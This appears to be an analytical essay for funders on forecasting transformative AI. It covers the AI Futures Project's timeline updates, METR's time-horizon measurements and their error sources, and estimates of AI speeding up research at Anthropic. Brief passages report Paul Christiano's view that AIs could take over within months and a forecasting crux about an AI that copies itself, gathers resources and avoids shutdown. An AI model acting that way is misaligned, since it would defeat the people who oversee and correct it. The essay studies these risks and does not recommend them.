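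The August update moved the medians less. Kokotajlo's moved seven or eight months earlier and Lifland's about half a year earlier. The team also published the spread of dates for an Automated Coder, including those of a third forecaster, Brendan Halstead.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
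| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These three people work together, use the same model and read the same evidence. Their 80% intervals are about 3, 23 and 43 years long. They nearly agree about how soon the milestone could come but disagree widely about how late it could be.

In the August update, Lifland and colleagues wrote that they felt "somewhat more confident". They had previously estimated the date from task lengths alone, and had now added estimates based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on the revenue of AI companies. For Kokotajlo, all three methods gave similar dates, which he took as a reason to narrow his forecast slightly. His colleagues adjusted in the other direction. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and used 60%, and Lifland lengthened his forecast to allow for mistakes in the model.

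Less than three months later, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published an estimate that AI had raised the overall pace of progress at the AI company Anthropic to 1.7 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues then checked their August forecasts and found that an acceleration that large by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive model-based forecast, Kokotajlo's.

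This should lower a funder's trust in the confidence expressed in August, though a 4% surprise alone isn't damning. A team that tracks dozens of quantities will see some unlikely results even if its model is good, and METR's estimate was imprecise enough that a figure well below or above its central one would not have surprised METR. But the whole model depends on the speed-up of AI research, so an error there matters more than an error about, say, public opinion. The team looked for what had gone wrong and reached no strong conclusions.

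The agreement between the three methods was also weaker evidence than it looked, because Kokotajlo chose the inputs for all of them. The team acknowledged in its notes that the forecasters may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed what they already believed. If one person's general sense of the pace of AI shapes every input, the methods can agree even when all three are wrong. By November they no longer agreed. The team's main model put the median for a Superhuman AI Researcher at February 2027 after the team matched it to the new acceleration, while the team's simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

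The new forecast is earlier but no more certain about the next few years. In the version of Kokotajlo's timeline that Ord used, AI that matches top experts had a 28% chance of arriving before January 2029. In November the team put the chance of such AI arriving before 2028 at 35–65%, depending on the forecaster. The variance of a yes-or-no forecast, p(1 − p), is 0.20 at 28% and peaks at 0.25 at 50%, the midpoint of the November range, so the November evidence moved the team towards maximum uncertainty about the near future. A funder who watched only the median would see it move much earlier but miss this increase in uncertainty.

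The team's changes of direction don't show that it reasons badly. Constant moves in one direction would have been more suspicious, because an observer could have predicted the next one. Funders have more reason to be wary of comparing dates across updates, because the team has changed what it forecasts. Until August, some members allowed for a deliberate slowdown and others didn't. Since then, every forecast has assumed that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible. Governments or the companies might slow development, so a funder who wants the likely actual date would need to move these forecasts later.

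The team also compares real events with its scenario *AI 2027*, and the results of this comparison have changed more gradually. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July, and by August it was 70–90%. In November, by contrast, the team judged that acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. These findings can both be true because the February and July figures average many measures, while the November one concerns a single mechanism. The people who replied disagree about how far that mechanism can advance AI.

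### Replies to the November forecast

The economist Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but within weeks he had doubts. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that people are updating too quickly. METR's report is about AI that automates AI research. Getting from that to AI that beats top experts in every field might also require data about work outside AI companies, which could be slow to collect. The AI Futures Project's model treats that step as a matter of more AI research. Many people with long timelines disagree with this assumption, and METR's report contains no evidence on it.

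This objection applies to only half of the November forecast. AI that matches top experts in law, medicine or management could take many more years even if the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is as high as the team thinks. Tadepalli also disputes how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI, and that argument, if right, would weaken both halves.

Others accepted the direction of the change. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updates strongly towards early automation of AI research, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion afterwards. He separates the two because an explosion depends on whether each improvement in AI makes the next one easier to reach, even without more computing power. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, has said that AIs could take over within six to twelve months.

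The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes a position between these in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). He puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at not far under 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 even though nobody had slowed AI development. He warns against planning as if superintelligence in 2027 were the base case.

Mowshowitz also thinks that many of the revisions were overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months and METR's report mostly confirmed it. If he is right, forecasters underreacted to a series of strong signals and then corrected all at once, much like the participants in the experiments by Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler. A funder could then learn little from the large changes in November about when the evidence arrived. Tadepalli sees overreaction in the same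 events. Both could be right about different people, since only those who had ignored the companies' statements needed to make a large revision.

A funder can't make either correction without knowing what probability a forecaster gave in October. It helps to ask each adviser for their probability before and after the news. An adviser who went from 5% to 30% after METR's report now gives the same advice as one who stayed at 30%, even though they reacted to the report very differently.

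### Who was too slow

In November, the AI Futures Project found that AI had moved faster than it expected. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, had already found the same error almost everywhere when he scored 18 months of forecasts in October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd thought a good rule would have been to expect whatever the leaders promised in six months to take six to eighteen months.

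| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
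| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | about $65 billion |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by more. On FrontierMath, AI came close to his figure for 2030 more than three years early. Results for his other three formal forecasts were still within the ranges he had given, and he may prove too optimistic about total AI revenue.

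He gives two reasons for the misses. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether this would last. Many of his forecasts fell between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He had also misjudged how test scores rise. Under steady progress, a low score tends to double in about the same time wherever it starts, so a rise from 10% to 20% should take about as long as a rise from 2% to 4%, while a rise from 10% to 12% should take less time.

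OpenAI's 2026 solution to a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty surprised nearly everyone. Todd had put a 7% chance on AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert on the Institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040.

Some forecasters still underestimate how fast AI is improving. In the survey that began on 20 April 2026, the Institute asked for the longest software task, measured in human working time, that an AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The record then was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

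This record is a good reason to move short-run forecasts of AI's abilities earlier, but a weaker reason to do the same for TAI. The misses aren't independent. If the faster trend had faded in 2025, most of the same forecasts would have been too high, so 18 months of results are close to a single test of whether the trend would last. Forecasters also did much better on the questions closest to TAI itself. Most of them, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

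A funder of AI safety should therefore give less weight to the slow forecasts and act sooner. A funder of schools has learned less, because they care more about the later stage.

### Do near-term results settle long-run disputes?

Even if forecasters with early dates keep making more accurate short-run predictions, that may not be a good reason to trust their long-run ones. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice tested parts of the case for trusting them, with discouraging results.

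*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes an eight-week project in spring 2023 that brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The median worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI before 2100 at about 20%, and the median sceptic put it at about 0.1%. They read each other's arguments, debated them and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's mind. For each possible crux that events could settle by 2030, participants estimated how likely each answer was and what they would believe afterwards. The researchers could then calculate how much closer the two groups should expect to be in 2030.

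One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find an AI that could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' answers implied that settling this question would narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between the two groups by about one point, or 5%. The debate didn't bring the groups much closer either.

This study was about risk, so the 5% shouldn't be applied to dates. A sceptic could accept that TAI will come in 2030 and still think people will keep control of it. Near-term evidence should do more to settle a disagreement about the date, because AI research milestones lie on the way to TAI. But part of the gap was about speed. When the researchers asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of severe harms, including mass unhappiness and a collapse in population, the medians were 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.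 Many sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, and a few years of test results are poor evidence against that belief.

The second study reviewed a 2022 tournament in which experts and superforecasters predicted short-run events and risks to humanity up to 2100. Many of the short-run questions had resolved by 2025, and they showed that participants had underestimated AI progress. For example, an AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and domain experts had given it 8.6%.

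The Institute found no meaningful relationship between participants' accuracy on the questions that had been settled and their estimates of existential risk. The most accurate participants didn't share a view of the risks, so a funder can't pick a timeline simply by finding the forecaster with the best recent score. The short-run questions covered many subjects besides AI, however, so the result doesn't rule out that skill at predicting AI carries over to dates for TAI.

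Tadepalli's objection to the November forecast shows why this happens. Suppose one person expects automated AI research to lead quickly to AI that masters everything, and another expects it to stall for lack of data from other fields. Both can accurately predict the next year of progress in AI research, because their forecasts differ only after AI research is automated. A funder can use evidence from before that point to judge how soon the disagreement will be tested, but not who is right.

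### Broad timelines or early dates

Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that there isn't enough evidence to pin the date down, and that people should plan for a wide range instead of choosing between a short timeline and a long one. One reason is that well-informed people disagree. Another is that even forecasters known for predicting early arrival have wide distributions. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195, and Lifland's from 2028 to 2165.

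The AI Futures Project, Christiano and others now think the evidence favours early dates. They can point out that Ord wrote before METR's report, that most forecasts of AI's abilities have predicted slower progress than occurred, and that AI already contributes to its own development. Disagreement among experts is also a weaker reason for a broad timeline if some experts haven't caught up with the evidence.

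A broad timeline can stay broad after this kind of news. Ord's timeline has a 10% chance of TAI within three years, a median of 2038 and a 90% chance within a hundred years. Suppose the evidence of November was five times as likely if TAI arrives within three years as if it arrives later. The 10% then rises to 36%. If Ord's distribution runs smoothly between his published figures, the median moves to about 2033, while the 90% date is still about 70 years away. The factor of five is invented, and Tadepalli would choose a smaller one. But even with a factor of five, the evidence provides little information about how long TAI would take if it isn't close, so the relative odds of distant dates hardly change.

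So far, new evidence has repeatedly moved the early part of people's timelines and done much less to rule out late dates. In August, the AI Futures Project's three forecasters all thought an Automated Coder might arrive within months, but the dates by which they gave it a 90% chance of arriving differed by 40 years. Anyone arguing for a narrow timeline has to explain why progress couldn't stall, and measuring its current speed can't show that.

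Events through 2027 will test part of this dispute. Suppose a funder gives equal weight to two forecasts for AI that matches top experts by the end of 2027. The early forecast puts the chance at 50%, because that date is the middle of the team's range. The broad forecast puts it at 5%, which is roughly what Ord's distribution gives for TAI by then. If such an AI arrives in time, the weight on the early forecast rises to 91%. If it doesn't, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, the weight on the broad forecast rises to only 66%, so the funder would still have good reason to keep about a third of their weight on the early one.

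## What do scaling results and task-length trends tell us?

Most of the evidence that funders will see before the end of 2027 concerns the speed of AI progress. AI companies track how a model's errors shrink as they train it with more computation. Outside groups track what the finished models can do, and the best-known measure is METR's estimate of the length of tasks AI can complete. Both measures have followed fairly smooth curves for years. But nobody knows which point on either curve corresponds to TAI, so extending the curves doesn't give a date for its arrival.

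### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, that predicts a model's error from the resources that went into training it. The error, or loss, measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known example in 2022, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

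N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in its training text. The 1.69 is the loss, or prediction error, that would remain even with unlimited parameters and training text, because nobody can predict text perfectly. DeepMind trained its model Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and the formula gives a loss of 1.94 for those values. Ten times the computation, split evenly between a larger model and more text, would reduce the loss to 1.86.

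A forecaster can't tell from those two numbers whether the larger model will be able to debug a program. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a valuable ability may affect only a tiny share of that text. Many tasks also consist of a long chain of steps, so gradual improvement on each step can look like sudden improvement on the whole task. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 50-step task in 0.5% of attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds in 61%.

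The scaling law would fail in the strict sense if several developers competently trained much larger models and their losses were clearly above the predicted curve. But a funder has more reason to worry that loss will keep falling as predicted while models stop becoming more useful. That would be strong evidence that TAI will arrive later. A halt in spending on larger training runs would also delay TAI, but it wouldn't show that the scaling law was wrong.

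Outsiders can rarely check the strict version, because the leading companies seldom publish the losses of their largest models, but the missing data may not matter much. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that progress on a broad index of benchmarks sped up in early 2024, just as people were saying that pretraining, the stage these laws describe, was reaching its limits. The gains came with reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers train them with more reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and let them use more computation per question. The formula above includes neither change, so a funder who had lengthened their timeline because of disappointing losses would have made a mistake.

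### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025). This horizon is the length of task, measured by how long humans take, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate.

METR starts with a suite of self-contained tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person one second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. If METR has no reliable times for a task, it usually uses an expert's estimate.

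The AI then attempts each task several times. METR checks the runs for cheating, marks each one as a pass or a fail, and fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the chance of success is one half. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. With a β of 0.6, which roughly fits its results, its 80% horizon is 1.2 hours. Someone who needs a reliable worker would therefore use a horizon about one-tenth as long as someone who can discard half of the attempts.

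The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works. AI is typically several times faster than people on the tasks it completes. The AI also doesn't succeed half the time on every task of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

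### How fast horizons have grown

METR (2026) revised the suite in January, taking it from 170 tasks to 228, and from 14 tasks of eight hours or more to 31.

| Period | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, revised suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The 2019 figures match partly because METR kept its original estimates for the oldest models. The estimates since 2023 are about 20% shorter on the revised suite, mainly because the tasks changed. METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and those for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

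Individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. The first five rows below are the January estimates.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
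| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

The last interval is so wide because the suite had few tasks left that were hard for the models. None takes a person more than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks. When METR added results for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In November it published a new suite with much longer tasks and some that require judgement (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

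A doubling in task length doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks and estimated from the data how much harder longer tasks are. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

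This could have made progress in 2023 and 2024 look faster than it was, but it can't explain the rapid growth since then. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already reached one hour in February 2025, beyond the easy stretch, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours about a year later. That is 3.6 doublings, or one every three to four months.

### From a trend to a date

Suppose that AI could reliably complete 16-hour tasks in May 2026, and that the milestone a funder cares about requires 2,000-hour tasks, the length of a working year. Task length then has to grow 125-fold, which takes about seven doublings. If each doubling takes seven months, AI reaches the milestone after 49 months, in June 2030. If each takes four months, AI reaches it after 28 months, in September 2028.

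The length of the target matters just as much, and there is less evidence about it.

| Target | Doublings from 16 hours | At seven months each | At four months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 24 months | 14 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 49 months | 28 months |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 10.3 | 72 months | 41 months |

With a one-year task as the target, the projected date is 21 months later at the slower pace than at the faster one. At the faster pace, raising the target from a one-month task to a ten-year task delays the date by 27 months. METR can measure the pace better with each new model, but no measurement so far shows which target is right. When Kokotajlo cut his requirement for an Automated Coder from three years to one, he removed 1.6 doublings, which makes the date about six months earlier at the faster pace.

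A task-length target beyond a few weeks may not be meaningful. Cotra, who built the biological anchors model and now works at METR, argues on her blog Planned Obsolescence that people can't usefully split a one-hour debugging job among several workers, but nearly always split a project that takes several years. If most long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, AIs that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could form teams and take on projects of almost any size. The length of tasks AIs can complete would then start to grow faster than exponentially.

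Cotra doubts that this will work fully, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. A reader of Todd's article objected that a junior programmer who gets good at tasks that take several weeks doesn't become able to plan and lead a huge project as a result. A funder who accepts Cotra's argument should use the first row of the table, and one who accepts the reader's should use a lower row.

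### Has progress accelerated?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this in April on four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 37 benchmarks into one score;
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, on which a constant doubling time is a straight line;
- an index of results on mathematics tests;
- an index based on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems.

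Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Between them were a line with a possible bend, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and four curves that steepen by different amounts. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data and checked its predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. This penalises flexible curves that fit past data well but predict badly.

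Three of the four measures had accelerated since 2023. Across those three, the separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows models only five attempts per problem and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't trained for. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

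The three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning is easy to apply. A funder can conclude that AI progress sped up on checkable work. It is still unclear whether the pace will keep rising, because several of the steepening curves predicted about as well as the two lines. Those curves give similar forecasts over six months, but over five years one leads to steady fast progress and another to explosive progress.

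The ECI ranks models and shows changes in the pace of progress. Claude Sonnet 3.5 scores 130 on its scale and GPT-5 scores 150. But the index is also limited as a guide to when TAI will arrive, because nobody knows which score would correspond to TAI.

An index's results also depend on which benchmarks it includes. Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI, which Todd thinks includes more programming and agentic tasks (those an AI carries out over many steps). Claude Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months on that version, but outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch AI's version.

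Todd thought the most likely explanations for the jump were chance and an unusually large training run, neither of which would last. He named Mythos's 80% time horizon as a key measurement to watch, and expected it to be about six hours if the jump was real. METR's result in May was about half that, the 3.1 hours that overtook the Institute's panel. But the longer record is evidence of a lasting change. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR found Anthropic's index rose about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before.

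### A forecast that lasted a few weeks

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast what the longest 50% time horizon of any AI model would be at the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, at about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Her median was 24 hours because the trend might have sped up, and her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours.

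Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about 12 hours. That was still below Cotra's range for December, but ten months of the year remained, and she now found it implausible that AI would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks by the end of the year. Because the 12-hour estimate was so uncertain, she relied more on the fact that Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the suite's 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours. Her new guess for the year-end horizon was more than 100 hours.

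The November reports of about 40 hours, or a working week, suggest that she may have overcorrected, since that figure is at the top of her January range and well below 100 hours. The two suites contain different tasks, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is a reason to be careful with revisions made just after a surprising release. She had already given some weight to a faster trend in her January median, and a funder who had done the same would have been wrong by less than one doubling.

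### How far the numbers can be wrong

In March, METR (2026) examined several sources of error besides saturation, mostly using Opus 4.6, the model closest to the limit of the suite.

| Source of error | Effect on the estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Choice of curve | Up to 35% lower |
| Mistakes in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower, possibly anywhere from 0% to 60% |
| Leaving out public tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% for other models |

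The curve can give a model a shorter 50% horizon when its results improve. Like other models, Opus 4.6 sometimes fails very easy tasks, and this flattens the whole curve. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled.

Measured task lengths are noisy because people take different amounts of time to do the same task. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of the true length. The tasks that appear longest are therefore likely to include many overestimates, which inflates the measured horizons of the best models.

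The third row raises the possibility of contamination, meaning that the model saw test questions or answers during training. Excluding the roughly 15% of METR's tasks that are public lowers the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all of the difference comes from one set of machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is also good at similar problems elsewhere, so METR's analyst suspects that a few tasks have a large influence on the result. Even if contamination explained the entire drop, it would equal only about three months of progress at the faster pace.

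Most of METR's alternatives lower the horizon, but some corrections raise it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, notes that METR ignores the people who tried a task and failed. Counting them increases the estimated task lengths and raises horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models equally doesn't change the trend's slope. A bias that grows with task length would change the slope, for example if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

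A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which take about five months at the faster pace. Errors of this kind matter to someone planning next year's safety tests, but for a funder choosing between dates in 2028 and 2032, they matter less than the choice of target task length.

### Test tasks and real work

The larger doubt is whether progress on such tasks carries over to ordinary jobs. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people whose completion times set the task lengths were as new to the work as a freelancer on the first day. Real work often depends on colleagues and on knowledge nobody has written down. METR found that AI performance dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

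METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and using ordinary computer programs. METR found similar exponential trends, but the horizons differed greatly in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A funder therefore shouldn't apply the software figure to medicine or teaching, even if AI is improving quickly at both.

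The November tasks tested judgement directly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of the models met the standard for an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores.

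The writer Ramez Naam tried to measure the gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He converted ECI scores into 80% time horizons and compared them with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. His figures imply that OpenAI's agents could do only about 12 minutes of real research work at 80% reliability.

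If real work improves as fast as test tasks, a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which puts real work about 20 months behind at the faster pace. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the test trend predicts. If so, the gap is widening, and the delay can't be treated as fixed.

Critics have replied that the ECI is the wrong basis for Naam's conversion, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies he used, and that some of the internal tasks are impossible. The last objection is the most damaging to an 80% figure, because if more than a fifth of the tasks are impossible, even a perfect model would never reach 80%. Progress would also seem to slow as models ran out of possible tasks to improve on. Naam's multiples are therefore a poor guide to the length of the delay, but the failures that METR and Hong found don't depend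 on his conversion.

Time horizons measured in tests can also understate what AI can do. Cotra points to agents that, given exceptionally precise instructions, have written a web browser and a C compiler, each worth weeks or months of human work. Whether AI can do a job seems to depend at least as much on how well someone can specify and check the work as on how long it would take a person.

### Which readings should change a timeline

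A funder can learn the pace fairly quickly. If the horizon doubles every four months, it should grow 2.8-fold in six months; if it doubles every seven, it should grow 1.8-fold. Suppose a funder thinks the two paces equally likely, and measured growth is within a factor of two of true growth 95% of the time. Measuring 2.8-fold growth after six months would then raise the probability of the faster pace from 50% to 69%. After a full year the predictions are 8-fold and 3.3-fold, and measuring 8-fold growth would raise the probability from 50% to 96%. For a target horizon of one year, the two paces give arrival dates up to 21 months apart.

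| Reading | Effect on a timeline | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Horizons double in under three months for a year, at more than one company | Shorten | One large training run can't explain it |
| METR's staff start to find AI-designed evaluations useful | Shorten | Progress has reached work that computers can't check |
| Success on real work rises as fast as on test tasks | Shorten | The gap is a fixed delay |
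| Doubling times return to seven months or more for a year, on a suite with room at the top | Lengthen | The faster pace since 2024 was temporary |
| Several larger, well-run training runs bring little improvement in abilities | Lengthen | More computation has stopped paying off |
| Test scores keep rising while judgement tasks stay flat for a year or more | Lengthen, most of all for the wider economy | Checkable skills aren't carrying over |

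The two readings about judgement deserve more weight than their news coverage suggests, because they bear on the target as well as the pace. Flat results on judgement tasks should affect a safety funder's decisions less than a schools funder's, because an AI with poor judgement can still be dangerous at hacking, where success is easy to check.

Other news should not change a timeline. Examples are a record within the previous model's confidence interval, a higher score on a benchmark that models have nearly completed, a change in horizons caused by a new task suite, and a few months without a major release. A training loss that matches its predicted curve should not change a timeline either, because the forecaster already expected it. Opus 4.6 would have been a smaller surprise if Anthropic had spent six months on it.

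## How much does faster AI research tell us?

Time horizons and benchmark scores measure how capable AI is now. If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, later progress comes sooner, and dates extrapolated from the old pace are too late. Funders would also have less time to respond. They therefore have more reason to watch the speed of AI research than most other signposts.

Suppose a milestone is four years away at the old pace. If the pace doubles once and stays there, the wait falls to two years. If it instead keeps doubling, once at the start and again each time AI completes what used to be a year's progress, the four years of progress take 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months, or about 11 months in total. A funder who notices the halfway point then has just over two months left, rather than the two years they would have at the old pace. These numbers are invented, but Cotra similarly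 finds from real ones that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the current acceleration compounds.

### Code, labour and progress

Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up people or the work they do with it. It depends heavily on which work one measures, as three figures for Anthropic from the second half of 2026 show.

| What got faster | Measure | Increase |
|---|---|---|
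| Coding | Code contributed per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | More than 45 times |
| Research labour | Staff's own estimates in informal polls | About 12 times |
| Overall progress | Improvement of models on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times |

The figure for code comes from a securities filing that Infobae reported on in October. The other two come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

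Faster coding is the weakest evidence that AI research is speeding up. AI tends to write longer programs than people do, and people ask it for code they would never have bothered to write themselves. Coding is also only part of the job. If it takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster, a ten-hour project still takes five and a half hours, so the researcher is about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the researcher's speed.

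Faster research labour doesn't translate fully into faster progress either. Cotra explains that effective compute grows through both more training computation and better algorithms. If training computation grows no faster than before, and algorithms previously supplied between half and two-thirds of the growth, algorithms have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. She widens this range to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.

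Better algorithms come from experiments, which need computation as well as people. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that progress is proportional to the square root of each. Researchers would then have to work 4 to 9 times as fast to produce the whole acceleration on their own. Each discovery also makes the next one harder to find, so the uplift in researchers' speed has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Her rough estimate for today is an uplift of 10, which means that every researcher does ten days' work in a day.

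A doubling of overall progress because of AI is therefore a much stronger claim than a doubling of anyone's productivity.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

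Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 times or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

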